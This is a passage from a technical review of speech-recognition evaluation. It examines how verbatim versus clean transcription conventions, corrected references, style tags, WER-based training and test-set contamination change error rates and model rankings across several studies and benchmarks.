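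The other models fit the explanation less well. FastConformer is also a CTC model from NVIDIA, yet its two error rates are almost identical, as are wav2vec2's. SpeechBrain's Transformer is autoregressive, and its WER is more than 10 points lower on verbatim text. But the model gets most words wrong, so this result is probably weak evidence about style, and the longer verbatim reference lowers its WER anyway. A CTC model can also learn to leave out repetitions, because its encoder usually processes a long stretch of audio before the model picks any text. CTC probably makes verbatim output easier to learn but doesn't guarantee it.

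Architecture and benchmark pressure can also work together. If clean references dominate the benchmarks developers care about, designs that smooth speech will score better and more developers will adopt them. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to train one design on transcripts that follow different conventions, or different designs on identical transcripts, and compare the results.

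### Clean-up settings in dictation

Dictation services offer a more controlled comparison, because some let customers switch a clean-up setting on or off. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (*Beyond Word Error Rate*, 2026) tested 11 systems on 106 English messages that a member of the team read aloud. They scored the output against the script, meaning the message the user meant to send, and against a corrected version of what the reader said. The two texts differ in 85 of the messages but in only 4.2% of the words.

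The table gives the results for the 73 messages recorded in a quiet room, for the two services with such a setting.

| System | WER, script | WER, spoken words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Gemini, clean-up on | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| ElevenLabs, default | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| ElevenLabs, clean-up on | 5.1% | 4.5% |

When scored against the script, Gemini with clean-up on beats every other system, and its lead is larger than chance would explain. Gemini's default setting comes first when the reference is the spoken words. One would expect this reversal, but it is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.9-point gap runs from 0 to 1.8.

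The spoken reference might also have favoured some systems, because Mansoor and colleagues drafted it from places where several systems transcribed the same departure from the script. A listener then checked each proposed change. When the team rebuilt the reference without Gemini's contribution, the default setting's lead shrank to 0.5 points. With stricter rules for accepting changes, the clean-up setting led by 0.8 points. The choice is therefore clear for users who want tidy messages but not for those who want the exact words.

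ElevenLabs's two settings rank the same against both texts. The clean-up setting has the lower WER each time, even though the default setting is supposed to write everything as spoken. A buyer who needs verbatim text can't assume that the setting labeled verbatim will be the most accurate.

The script also doesn't exactly match the recording, because the reader skipped 88 of its words and changed 123 others. A system that transcribed those passages faithfully lost points for the reader's slips.

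Koluguri, Meister and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-ASR*, test whether models can change style on request. The team, from NVIDIA, took recordings from seven public data sets and paired them with instructions such as writing numbers as words or removing hesitations. On the recordings that test number formats, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen had the lowest WER of four models when nobody specified a format, at 10.56%. With the instructions it came last, at 11.32%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni led with 9.84%. (One of the four, Parakeet, can't take instructions and kept its default score of 11.16%.)

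These gaps are small, and another Qwen3 model wrote the reference texts before people checked them, which might have helped Qwen3-Omni. Instructions also caused some errors. When the prompt listed names that might occur in the audio, Qwen3-Omni inserted some that nobody had said, and its WER on those recordings rose from about 5% to 13%.

Koluguri and colleagues say that a model's rank on any single benchmark often reflects how well it happens to match that data set's quirks. This view is notable coming from researchers at NVIDIA, whose models have done well on the Open ASR Leaderboard. They give examples of references that treat the same thing differently, but they don't measure how much of any model's rank comes from matching those quirks.

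### Cleaning rules that reorder commercial services

An auditor with only one reference can still change the ranking by choosing how thoroughly to clean the texts. The audit by Mei and colleagues shows this for six commercial services. The table gives each service's average WER at three levels of cleaning, measured on 4,342 clips of speakers with aphasia.

| Service | Uncleaned | Fillers removed | Fillers, fragments and repetitions removed |
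|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI | 78% | 20% | 19% |
| Google Chirp | 32% | 23% | 21% |
| Amazon | 58% | 25% | 24% |
| OpenAI Whisper | 57% | 26% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 28% | 26% |
| AssemblyAI | 61% | 30% | 24% |

Rev AI ranks last on uncleaned text and first once fillers are removed. Fillers alone are unlikely to explain why its WER fell from 78% to 20%. For speakers without aphasia, its WER also fell from 42% to 10%, and fillers make up far less than a third of ordinary speech. The uncleaned scores probably also count differences in punctuation and capitalization as errors, which would make them a poor guide to performance under any legitimate convention.

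The two cleaned columns are therefore more informative. Microsoft beats AssemblyAI when the researchers remove only fillers, but falls behind it when they also remove fragments and repetitions. Whisper overtakes Amazon with the same change. (Mei and colleagues write that Amazon is ahead after the most thorough cleaning, but Whisper is ahead in their tables.) Whisper sometimes drops repetitions, so it benefits when the reference leaves them out too. Rev AI and Google keep the top two places in both columns, so a buyer looking for the best service would make the same choice either way.

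The researchers collected these transcripts in October 2023, and the services have changed since then. The ranking also depended on the speakers. Whisper came third of six for people with anomic aphasia, a mild form, and last for people with global aphasia, the most severe, although only 12 speakers had global aphasia. The cleaning rules were the same for both groups, so the difference reflects what kind of speech each service handles well.

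An earlier version of the audit, *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2025), warns that companies which audit their own products could pick the results that suit them. The table shows that AssemblyAI and Microsoft could each truthfully report beating the other, from the same recordings and the same output, by choosing different levels of cleaning. Publishing the ranking at every level would make such a choice visible, but it wouldn't settle which level is right. The researchers argue that the people who use the transcripts should have a say in that.

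### African American English and measured racial gaps

References also affect comparisons between groups of speakers. Audits have found that commercial recognisers make more errors for Black speakers than for white ones. Some of the measured gap could come from how transcribers write African American English, which has less settled spelling conventions than standard American English.

*Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* examines about 10 hours of interviews in African American English. The researchers compared four human transcripts of each recording. Linguists who knew the dialect wrote one, Rev supplied two, and another company, Amberscript, supplied the fourth. For one of the Rev transcripts, the researchers specified an African American accent when they ordered it. They also ran Rev's own recogniser and an earlier version of Whisper.

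To separate style from other differences, they aligned every pair of transcripts and ran each difference through a set of automatic tests. The tests looked for three kinds of variation:

- Verbatim differences, such as a missing filler, an "uh" in place of an "um", or a dropped repetition.
- Differences in grammar between African American English and standard American English. A speaker may say "she working", for example, where standard English has "she is working". The researchers wrote 17 tests of this kind.
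- Different ways of writing reduced forms, such as "gonna" and "going to".

Verbatim differences were the most common of the three, followed by grammar. Reduced forms accounted for very few.

When the researchers scored the human transcripts against each other, WER ranged from about 10% to 20%, even though all three transcripts they had ordered were supposed to be verbatim. Even Rev's two versions, which share a style guide, differed by about 10%. A recogniser's WER could change by 5 points depending on which human transcript served as the reference. Both recognisers did worst against Amberscript's version, though, and a shift in the same direction for both changes their scores more than their order.

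The tests compare transcripts without checking the audio. If one transcript has "she working" and another has "she is working", the program labels the difference as grammar, whether a transcriber standardised the sentence on purpose or misheard it. The counts therefore show how many differences style could explain, and the number it does explain may be lower.

To see what this implies for racial gaps, divide each group's WER into recognition errors R and mismatches of style S. The measured gap between Black and white speakers is then

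$$(R_B - R_W) + (S_B - S_W)$$

Only the first bracket measures how much worse the machine recognises one group's words. The study shows that changing the reference can move a recogniser's WER for speakers of African American English by about 5 points. It has no recordings of white speakers, so it can't show whether their WER would move by the same amount. If it did, the gap would stay the same, but if it moved by only 2 points, the gap would change by 3. Transcription style could make a measured gap too large or too small, but nothing in the study suggests that it explains the whole gap.

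Some differences in S can misrepresent the speaker. Leaving out an "um" rarely does, but changing "she working" to "she is working" replaces the speaker's grammar with someone else's. For this reason, the researchers rank grammar as the most potentially misleading of their three kinds of difference. In its style guide, Rev tells transcribers to follow English grammar conventions while keeping the integrity of what the speaker said, but these instructions can conflict in this dialect. An evaluator who accepted both versions as correct would lower the measured error rate partly by hiding a real fault.

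### Corrected transcripts of parliament and earnings calls

The references compared so far are each supposed to be right, but a reference can also change because someone finds mistakes in it. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis manually corrected the references for 628 VoxPopuli clips and six long Earnings22 recordings. *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) reports that the average WER fell by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on Earnings22.

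One VoxPopuli reference began "Furthermore the AFET opinion divides eligible countries" and ended with "third counties". The speaker said "the opinion of AFET" (the European Parliament's foreign affairs committee) and "third countries". A recogniser that transcribed the speaker's words perfectly would be marked as making four errors in 23 words, a WER of 17%. "Counties" is plainly a typing error. "The AFET opinion" looks more like an editor's improvement, and if editors of parliamentary records make such changes consistently, it is part of a transcription convention.

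The corrections removed most of the apparent errors of some strong systems. On the corrected VoxPopuli clips, the error rate of Mistral's Voxtral Small fell by 4.6 points to 1.8%, which implies that it was about 6.4% before. More than two thirds of its measured errors had come from the reference.

Changing the reference lowered Rev AI's WER on VoxPopuli by 5.4 points but raised that of Google's Chirp 2 by 1.4, the only increase. Any system that had trailed Chirp 2 by less than 4.9 points and improved by the average amount would have overtaken it. On Earnings22, every system improved, and at least one pair near the top kept its order. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro now has a WER of 4.4% and NVIDIA's Parakeet 4.9%, and the published changes imply that their earlier scores were about 11.3% and 12.3%.

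The overall ranking is less useful for judging the corrections, because Artificial Analysis changed several other things too. It added a private test set that counts for half the score, revised its normaliser, and dropped AMI meeting recordings because fixing their transcripts would have required too many judgement calls. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 came first in the new ranking with 2.3%, but nobody could tell from that figure how much the corrected references helped it.

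Correcting a transcript also means choosing a convention. Artificial Analysis kept repetitions and added missing ones, kept speakers' grammatical mistakes, and removed cut-off words because it considers them too ambiguous to transcribe. If someone says "I, I want two ti- tickets", the corrected reference would be "I I want two tickets". A recogniser that outputs "I want two tickets" makes one deletion, and one that outputs "I I want two ti- tickets" makes one insertion, so both have a WER of 20%. Neither a captioning company nor a speech therapist would want this exact form. A lower WER after such corrections therefore reflects both more accurate recognition and closer agreement with this convention.

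Chirp 2's WER rose with the corrected references, although careful corrections should help a recogniser that follows the audio. This means its output had agreed with the old wording more often than with the new, by roughly 1.4 words in every 100. Chirp 2 may drop repetitions from all speech, so that the restored repetitions now count as errors. Google may have trained it on parliamentary transcripts, from which it learned the editors' habits. It may also have seen the test transcripts themselves and memorised them. These explanations are plausible because *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* found recognisers that reproduce errors in VoxPopuli's references.

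Artificial Analysis has published the corrected transcripts, so anyone with access to Chirp 2 could sort its new errors by type. If nearly all of them were missing repetitions, the most likely cause would be a general preference for clean text. If Chirp 2 also wrote "the AFET opinion" where the speaker said "the opinion of AFET", that preference couldn't explain the change. A buyer who needs faithful parliamentary transcripts could reject Chirp 2 without knowing the cause. Finding the cause would take experiments that change the training transcripts or the audio, because any of these histories could produce the same scores.

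## Training experiments: how recognisers acquire a convention

Researchers can find out where a recogniser's style comes from by training recognisers on transcripts in different styles and comparing their output. These experiments can also show whether a recogniser that leaves out disfluencies has lost the ability to transcribe them or has only learned not to. If it has only learned not to, changing a setting might be enough to bring them back.

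### Mixing verbatim and clean transcripts

Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026), in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, trained copies of the medium-sized Whisper model on mixtures of verbatim and clean transcripts, with the verbatim share ranging from 0% to 100%. They tested each copy on recordings full of fillers, repetitions and cut-off words, and counted how many of these it transcribed.

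They report the result as an F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of disfluencies in the output that are correct, with recall R, the share of real disfluencies that the output contains:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a speaker produces 10 disfluencies and the recogniser writes 6, of which 5 are correct. Precision is 83%, recall is 50%, and F1 is 62.5%. To get a high F1, a recogniser has to find most of the disfluencies and add few false ones.

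When between 15% and 85% of the training transcripts were verbatim, the copies of Whisper wrote some disfluencies and dropped others, and users could not control which. With 10% verbatim transcripts, F1 was 2%, compared with 12% on the English test before this training. Training on mostly clean transcripts therefore removed most of the little verbatim output Whisper had produced.

A recogniser that minimises expected word errors should switch abruptly from omitting repetitions to writing them when references keep more than half. Ordinary training has a different aim, which is to make the training transcripts as probable as possible. If a share q of transcripts keep a repetition, and the model gives the repetition a probability p, training minimises

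$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when p = q, so the model learns the proportions of the mixture instead of settling on one style. Its estimate of p also varies with the surrounding words and sounds, which probably explains why the copies kept one repetition and dropped the next.

Wagner and colleagues then repeated the experiment with style tags, which are markers placed before the text that control whether the model writes verbatim or clean text. During training, the same recording could appear with either transcript, always with the matching tag. F1 stayed around 80% across the mixtures, even when only 10% of the transcripts were verbatim. A small amount of verbatim data was therefore enough, as long as the transcripts were tagged.

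### When the recording gives the style away

A tag works less well if the recording itself predicts the style. Poncelet and Van hamme (2025), in *Leveraging Broadcast Media Subtitle Transcripts for Automatic Speech Recognition and Subtitling*, trained recognisers for Flemish, the Dutch spoken in Belgium, using 240 hours of varied speech with verbatim transcripts and 720 hours of television with subtitles. Subtitlers shorten and rephrase what people say, and often replace dialect with standard Dutch. For Norwegian television, *Whispering in Norwegian* (2024) estimates that a word-for-word transcript would have a WER of around 30% against the subtitles.

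The table gives WER on two verbatim test sets, one from the same collection as the verbatim training data and one from television. The last column gives the BLEU score for each system's subtitles, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with a reference (higher is better).

| Training method | WER, varied speech | WER, television | BLEU, subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim data only | 10.71% | 14.06% | 29.88 |
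| Subtitles added as if they were verbatim | 13.74% | 30.34% | 51.05 |
| Subtitles added, with a style tag | 9.38% | 20.99% | 50.63 |
| Subtitles added, with a separate decoder for each style | 10.01% | 10.76% | 46.16 |
| Separate decoders and an additional subtitle encoder | 8.78% | 9.93% | 51.17 |

Adding the subtitles without labelling them made the recogniser much better at producing subtitles but more than doubled its WER on verbatim television transcripts. This is direct evidence that training towards one convention can harm performance under another. Some of the harm may have come from inaccurate subtitle timing, which paired some recordings with the wrong words. But the same subtitles lowered verbatim WER when the model had a separate decoder (the part that writes the text) for each style. The recordings therefore helped the model recognise television speech, and most of the damage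 came from treating their subtitles as verbatim transcripts.

The style tag helped on varied speech but not on television, where WER was still about 7 points higher than without any subtitles. Poncelet and Van hamme think the decoder had learned to distinguish the two data sets and wrote subtitle-like text for television even when the tag was set to verbatim. In their training data, television always came with subtitles, so the model could predict the style from the sound and rely less on the tag. Wagner and colleagues trained their model on both kinds of transcript for the same recordings, so only the tag indicated which kind to write. That difference probably explains why their tags worked better, although the two studies also used different models and languages.

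### Training 27 markers and nothing else

To find out whether Whisper could already transcribe disfluencies, Wagner and colleagues froze all 764 million of its parameters and trained only the embeddings of 27 new markers. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a marker inside the model. Most of the markers were style tags and labels for sounds such as coughs. The verbatim training data was all in English.

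F1 rose from 12% to 53% in English and from 10% to 79% in German. Since nothing else in the model had changed, it must already have been able to detect many of these disfluencies, and the training taught it when to write them.

Part of the gain came from the new vocabulary, because Whisper had no marker for a cough or a sigh and so scored zero on such sounds. Repetitions are a better test because they need no new vocabulary. Their F1 rose from 8% to 45% in English and from 4% to 83% in German.

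Whisper's behaviour before training is clearer in German than in English. Its English output had 10 additional words for every 100 in the clean reference, which is hard to reconcile with its very low F1. It may have been writing phrases such as "you know" that the clean reference leaves out but the F1 score doesn't fully credit. Its German output had only 4 additional words per 100, as one would expect from a model that drops most disfluencies. But the German test has only 202 sentences, which the researchers recorded themselves, and they warn that their disfluencies may sound less natural than real ones.

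In the next stage they trained the decoder as well, still without any German verbatim data. With the tags, F1 reached 91% in English and 94% in German, compared with 81% and 60% without them. The encoder, which analyses the sound, stayed frozen throughout, so even this larger gain didn't require a change in how the model analyses sound.

### What verbatim training costs on clean references

The same three researchers had earlier tried to give Whisper a verbatim style. In *CrisperWhisper*, Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag (2024) trained Whisper's large model on AMI meetings, on podcast clips containing "uh" and "um", and on read sentences that they had checked for verbatim transcription. They used no style tag, so the training changed the model's default style.

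On AMI, WER fell from 16.82% to 9.72%, and on TED talks it fell from 4.01% to 3.26%. Results on LibriSpeech and Common Voice hardly changed, as expected for read speech. The omission rate fell from 11.77% to 2.26% on AMI and from 3.08% to 0.75% on TED talks. (The paper labels this an insertion rate but describes it as measuring omissions.) Subtracting omissions from WER leaves all other errors, which rose from about 5.1% to 7.5% on AMI and from 0.9% to 2.5% on TED talks. The whole improvement therefore came from omitting fewer words. This is consistent with a change in transcription style, though some of the recovered words may have been ordinary speech that Whisper had missed. CrisperWhisper was also trained on AMI, which gave it an advantage on that test set because both the recording conditions and the convention were familiar.

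The 2026 paper scores several systems against verbatim and clean references for the same English recordings. The table also gives insertions per 100 words against the clean reference.

| System | WER, verbatim reference | WER, clean reference | Insertions, clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 10.9% | 14.2% | 10.1 |
| CrisperWhisper | 6.4% | 20.5% | 16.5 |
| Reverb | 5.2% | 11.5% | 6.4 |
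| Whisper medium, only new markers trained | 9.1% | 12.3% | 7.9 |
| Decoder trained, without tags | 5.5% | 18.8% | 15.9 |
| Decoder trained, with tags | 4.0% | 9.4% | 4.2 |

CrisperWhisper does better than Whisper medium on the verbatim reference but worse on the clean one because of insertions. Substitutions stay between 2 and 3 per 100 words for every system in the table. The model with tags does better than both of them on both references, so the trade-off applies only to a model with one fixed style.

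These recordings come from a single speaker in a studio, so the result may not carry over to clinical speech. On AphasiaBank, CrisperWhisper had a higher WER than ordinary Whisper even against the verbatim reference.

Rev's open model, Reverb, gets its adjustable style in a similar way. Bhandari and colleagues adapted a method for multilingual recognisers that gives some layers additional weights for each language. They instead added weights for each transcription style, in the first and last blocks of both the encoder and the decoder. For one podcast clip, the clean setting gives "and if you try and understand which ones there are it's a long list". The verbatim setting begins "and and if you if you try" and ends "it's it's a it's a long list". At the halfway setting, the model keeps "if you if you" but writes "it's a" only once.

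### Splitting WER into content and style

A model with a style setting lets evaluators match the output to the reference. For models without one, Wagner and colleagues propose splitting WER into two parts. The content loss rate is the share of words in the clean reference that are missing from the output. They attribute the rest of WER to style:

$$\text{style}=\text{WER}-\text{content loss rate}$$

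On TED-LIUM, a set of TED talks, Whisper has a WER of 5.7% against a verbatim reference and 7.3% against a clean one. Its content loss is 3.8% in both cases, so style accounts for the remaining 1.9 or 3.5 points. On AMI, style accounts for about 60% of Whisper's reported WER. Verbatim and clean transcripts of the same recordings differ by 3.7% WER on TED-LIUM and 12.1% on AMI. TED-LIUM's original transcripts mix the two styles, including repetitions but not fillers or cut-off words.

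The split is useful but approximate. The content loss rate doesn't include insertions, so invented words are counted as style differences. If the speaker says "I want two tickets" and the output is "I want two tickets please", WER is 25%, content loss is zero, and the whole error is counted as style. This matters on AMI, where models often insert words that nobody said.

The formula can also make style look less important than it is, because it subtracts rates with different denominators. Suppose the verbatim reference is "I um I want two tickets" and the output is "I want too tickets". The output has three errors against six reference words, so WER is 50%. It is missing one of the four words in the clean reference, so content loss is 25%, and the formula attributes the remaining 25% to style. A direct count puts style at 33%, because two of the six words in the verbatim reference are missing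 for reasons of style.

The 60% figure also doesn't apply to scores on the Open ASR Leaderboard. Wagner and colleagues removed capitals and punctuation before scoring but apparently kept fillers, which the leaderboard's normaliser deletes. Style should therefore account for a smaller share of errors on the leaderboard.

They offer another sign that Whisper has no fixed transcription style. They had it produce ten candidate transcripts for each clip and compared the two that differed most. The typical difference was 15.1% of characters on disfluent AMI clips and zero on clear audiobooks. Their own model's candidates differed by 11.2% with clean tags and 8.1% with verbatim tags. Training on AMI probably also made that model more certain of the words, so the tags may not account for all of the reduction.

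### Whisper trained on the Swiss German test set

People in German-speaking Switzerland speak dialects with no standard spelling and usually write in Standard German. A recogniser for Swiss German therefore has to translate as well as transcribe, and several translations of a sentence can be correct. In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, Akeret (2026) trained Whisper's large model mainly on television subtitles and parliamentary records, then tested it on ASGDTS, a public benchmark of 5,750 recordings that shares no data with the training set.

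| System | Additional training data | Test data | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | None | ASGDTS | 28.56% |
| Akeret's best model on the full test | 785 hours of subtitles and parliamentary records | ASGDTS | 25.60% |
| Michaud (2024) | About 870 hours, with ASGDTS listed among the sources | ASGDTS | 17.5% |
| D'Intino and Hutter (2025) | 300 hours of radio and television | Held-out part of the same collection | 17.1% |
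| Timmel and colleagues (2024) | About 1,033 hours, roughly half in the test set's convention | A different benchmark | 12.1% |
| Whisper trained on the test set | ASGDTS | 200 clips from ASGDTS | 13.88% |

The last row is from Akeret's demonstration of how easily a model can get a low score. This training lowered Whisper's WER on the same 200 clips from 25.68% to 13.88%, using no Swiss German data from outside the benchmark.

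Akeret calls this "self-training", which usually means that a model learns from its own transcripts. Here the labels seem to have been the benchmark's reference transcripts, and Akeret describes the procedure as training on the test set's data and the result as memorisation. The model that scored 13.88% had therefore probably been trained on the same transcripts used to score it. In a separate experiment, mixing Whisper's own transcripts into the labels barely changed the WER, which was 26.49% compared with 26.54% for the original subtitles.

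Akeret concludes that the benchmark mainly measures convention matching, but this experiment can't distinguish convention matching from memorisation. A model trained on the test references can learn that they tend to use the simple past tense, but it can also memorise individual sentences. Training the model on half of the clips and comparing its results on the two halves would help to separate these effects. Improvement on the unseen half would have to come from learning something general, such as the convention or the sound of the dialect, and any additional improvement on the seen half would come from memorisation.

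Another of Akeret's results suggests that memorisation can greatly improve a model's score. Phi-4-multimodal, a language model that accepts audio, reached 3.9% after training on all 5,750 clips. The speakers in those clips had read Standard German sentences and translated them aloud into dialect. Someone who reads *machte* ("did") will typically say the dialect equivalent of *hat gemacht* ("has done"), so a model can't tell from the audio which form the original sentence used. Knowing which forms the benchmark generally uses would help it guess, but guessing right that often probably requires having seen the sentences.

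The published systems also differ in how much leaked test answers could have improved their scores. Michaud's documentation lists the test set among the data used for training and evaluation, which suggests a leak but doesn't establish one. D'Intino and Hutter used separate training and test recordings from the same broadcasts, so their system could benefit from a familiar convention and recording conditions without having been trained on the test answers. Timmel and colleagues also kept training and test sentences apart. Akeret notes that Timmel and colleagues' training lowered WER by 46%, the same proportion as training Whisper on the test set, and suggests that convention matching alone could explain a fall of that size. But their model was also trained on hundreds of hours of Swiss German and may have become better at recognising it.

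Akeret also found that models with more Swiss German training gained less from training on the test set. The strongest one ended at a WER of 20.91%, compared with 13.88% for ordinary Whisper. Akeret reads this as more evidence that the benchmark rewards convention over comprehension. But every model got the same short training, so the result could equally mean that a model which has already learned one subtitle style takes longer to learn another. Akeret's comparison of an 11.80-point gain from the test set with a 0.08-point gain from legitimate training is also misleading, because it sets Whisper's score on the 200 easier clips against the trained model's score on all 5,750. On the full set, legitimate training lowered WER by 2.96 points.

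To estimate how many errors were real, Akeret wrote a program that sorts whole sentences into categories such as correct, differently worded, partly wrong and wrong. "Content WER" (cWER) counts only the errors in sentences that are partly or completely wrong, and is 13.8% for the best model. The other sentences made up 64% of the total, and the program classified all their differences from the reference as stylistic.

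Because the program sorts sentences, not words, cWER includes harmless differences in any sentence that also contains a mistake. A manual check of 60 sentences found that 40% of those labelled partly wrong differed only in style. Correcting for such mislabelling lowers the estimate to 8.5%, but that figure is rough because the sample is so small. Akeret also compares the 13.8% with other systems' ordinary WERs of 17.1% and 17.5%. This comparison is unfair because removing stylistic differences would lower those scores too.

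### Training on the metric itself

Ordinary training increases the probability of each word in the reference, while evaluators count word errors. For many years, researchers have tried to close this gap by training on the errors directly. *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) gives the formula for minimum word error rate training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \hat P(h_i\mid x)\,R(h_i,h^{r})$$

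For a recording $x$, the recogniser produces several candidate transcripts $h_i$. $R$ is the number of word errors in $h_i$ compared with the reference $h^r$, and $\hat P$ is the probability the model gives $h_i$ relative to the other candidates. Training lowers the average number of errors by moving probability from worse candidates to better ones.

*Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of training at Google. With four candidate transcriptions for each recording, WER fell from 8.1% to 7.5% for one model and from 7.2% to 6.9% for another. The training and test data both came from Google's voice-search traffic, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would have done under another convention.

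Training on WER should push a model towards a single style. If the references keep 40% of repetitions, ordinary training would leave the model writing each one with a probability of 40%. Training on WER would teach it to leave them all out, since that produces fewer errors on average. Training on WER should therefore reduce the mixed, unpredictable output that Wagner and colleagues observed, at the expense of whichever convention is in the minority. They didn't train on WER, so their results don't test this prediction.

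Reinforcement learning has revived the idea of training directly on WER, now for recognisers built on large language models. *Mega-ASR* (2026), for example, uses a WER reward as a "direct anchor to the evaluation metric". It multiplies this by a second reward that discourages repeated phrases, because the model sometimes repeats itself in a loop. Depending on how strict the second reward is, it could also discourage the model from transcribing repetitions that the speaker actually said.

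*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, a paper from Amazon, tested a reward based on WER on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning lowered the larger model's WER from 25.48% to 21.42% on People's Speech, a varied English collection, and from 9.66% to 8.98% on VoxPopuli in five languages, but raised it slightly on audiobooks, from 4.87% to 4.95%. The researchers then tested the models on AMI meetings, which they had left out of training. The table gives the results before and after reinforcement learning, with insertions and deletions per 100 words.

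| Model and microphone | WER | Insertions | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, headset | 56.0% → 20.0% | 38.4 → 2.8 | 10.3 → 11.0 |
| 2 billion, distant | 87.9% → 37.6% | 56.7 → 7.4 | 16.6 → 18.1 |
| 8 billion, headset | 100.3% → 22.2% | 82.0 → 4.6 | 10.5 → 11.6 |
| 8 billion, distant | 228.0% → 39.7% | 195.4 → 9.0 | 17.4 → 20.2 |

The fall in insertions is far too large to be a change of style. The models had been inserting long stretches of text that nobody had spoken, and the training largely stopped this, which is an improvement under any convention. Deletions rose a little in every case. The models could have left out more disfluencies, which AMI's references keep, or more words that are hard to hear. The paper doesn't report which words were deleted.

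The researchers came closest to a test under another standard when they trained the smaller model on AMI itself. With the WER reward, its error rate on headset recordings fell to 15.55%, but it rose from 4.83% to 6.59% on English audiobooks and from 5.35% to 10.34% on French ones. Disfluency style can explain little of these increases, since audiobooks contain few disfluencies. More likely, the model adapted to English meetings and lost some of what it had learned about other speech. On most of the other tests, ordinary training on AMI raised error rates more than training with the WER reward did.

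A WER reward also depends only on how the output compares with the reference transcript, not on the recording. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounded in Sound* that a model can therefore earn the reward by guessing likely words. They added a second reward from a separate, frozen model that scores how well a transcript fits the audio. Compared with a WER reward alone, this reduced insertions by 28% on AMI's headset recordings and 22% on its distant ones. WER fell from 35.89% to 34.71% on the distant recordings, with no clear change on the headset ones.

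Deletions rose slightly against AMI's references, so the audio-based reward showed no sign of favouring verbatim text, even though the repeated words are in the recording. But Xiong and colleagues trained on audiobooks, which gave the model few repetitions to learn from. Whether such a reward could offset the effect of clean references remains untested.

Developers can also change the reward itself. *Low-Latency LLM-Based Streaming Multi-Talker ASR with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives deletions additional weight when training a recogniser for conversations between two people. Omitted words fell from 12.2% to 9.5% for one speaker and from 14.4% to 8.1% for the other. If a deletion costs w times as much as an insertion, and the references keep a share q of repetitions, writing one pays when 1 − q < wq, or

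$$q>\frac{1}{1+w}$$

Doubling the penalty for deletions lowers the threshold from one half to one third. A developer who wants verbatim output could use this to offset the effect of mostly clean references, though the model might also write more words that nobody said.

### A default that someone has to make switchable

Whisper leaves out disfluencies mostly by default, not because it has lost the ability to transcribe them. Training a few markers brought much of that ability back, even in a language with no verbatim training data, and the fully trained version improved under both conventions.

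Other recognisers may have less ability to transcribe verbatim than Whisper, which learned from 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts in many styles, probably including verbatim ones. Even the copies that Wagner and colleagues trained only on clean transcripts started from that earlier training. None of these studies trained a recogniser on clean transcripts alone and then tried to switch it to verbatim, so it isn't known how well such a model could make the switch.

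Cut-off words also remain difficult. After full training with tags, the F1 for these was 43% in English, although the model wrote something in the right place 95% of the time. It often detected the started word but didn't mark it as unfinished, as the hyphen does in "ti- tickets". A therapist studying a patient's false starts might still have to listen to those passages.

Switching the default also requires someone who can train the model. A clinic whose commercial service has no verbatim setting can't get verbatim transcripts from it, even if the model is still able to produce them.

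If the recording survives, a model can sometimes restore the disfluencies missing from a clean transcript. Wagner and colleagues trained a model to do this using the recording and the clean transcript together. On 1,342 meeting clips with unusual words, its verbatim transcripts had a WER of 4.4% and kept 96% of the unusual words, compared with 12.8% and 7% when it worked from the audio alone. The method could make verbatim training data and second reference transcripts much cheaper, but people would need to check a benchmark built this way, because recognisers that share the model's mistakes could otherwise get better scores.

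## Tests of whether recognisers follow the benchmark against the audio

Poncelet and Van hamme trained a recogniser on subtitled television, and it still wrote subtitle-like text for television when its style tag was set to verbatim. Similarly, when a recording sounds like a clip from a public benchmark, recognisers that compete on that benchmark may write what its references tend to contain, even if the speaker said something else.

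In August 2026, researchers at Hume AI, a company that sells voice AI, published tests of whether 11 widely used open models follow the benchmark when the audio differs from it. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* gives the full results, and Lebryk and colleagues summarised them in a post written with Hugging Face.

The tests use places where the recording gives no reason to prefer the reference transcript's wording. The reference may differ from what the speaker said, the researchers may have silenced the word, or two spellings may sound the same. The main measure is the acceptance rate, the share of these places where a model's output matches the reference. If the reference has 10 errors and a model repeats 3 of them, the acceptance rate is 30%.

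The researchers used VoxPopuli's parliamentary speeches and LibriSpeech's audiobooks. For comparison, they made two new collections that postdate every model's training. One consists of European Parliament recordings from June 2026, which they paired with transcripts using VoxPopuli's original procedure. The other contains audiobooks by 14 readers who had only recently begun recording for LibriVox, the volunteer project behind LibriSpeech.

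### Repeating the reference's mistakes

To find reference errors without checking every clip by hand, the researchers used four of the 11 models as a panel: Kimi-Audio, Qwen3-ASR, Voxtral and Moonshine. They picked these because their output closely matched the sounds in the recordings. All four differed from the reference in the same way at 1,113 places in VoxPopuli. The reference had a different word from the one spoken at 586 of these places, left out something the speaker said at 441, and added something at 86. A panel member can't repeat an error that it helped flag, so the researchers scored each member on the places where the other three agreed.

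They then compared the flagged places with Artificial Analysis's manual corrections to part of VoxPopuli. The human correctors had also marked 93% of the flagged places. The table gives each model's acceptance rate on both sets of errors.

| Model | Developer | Errors flagged by the panel | Errors marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Cohere Labs | 30% | 52% |
| Canary-Qwen | NVIDIA | 23% | 41% |
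| Granite Speech 4.1 | IBM | 21% | 42% |
| Higgs Audio v3 | Boson AI | 21% | 39% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Microsoft | 19% | 38% |
| Parakeet-TDT | NVIDIA | 18% | 38% |
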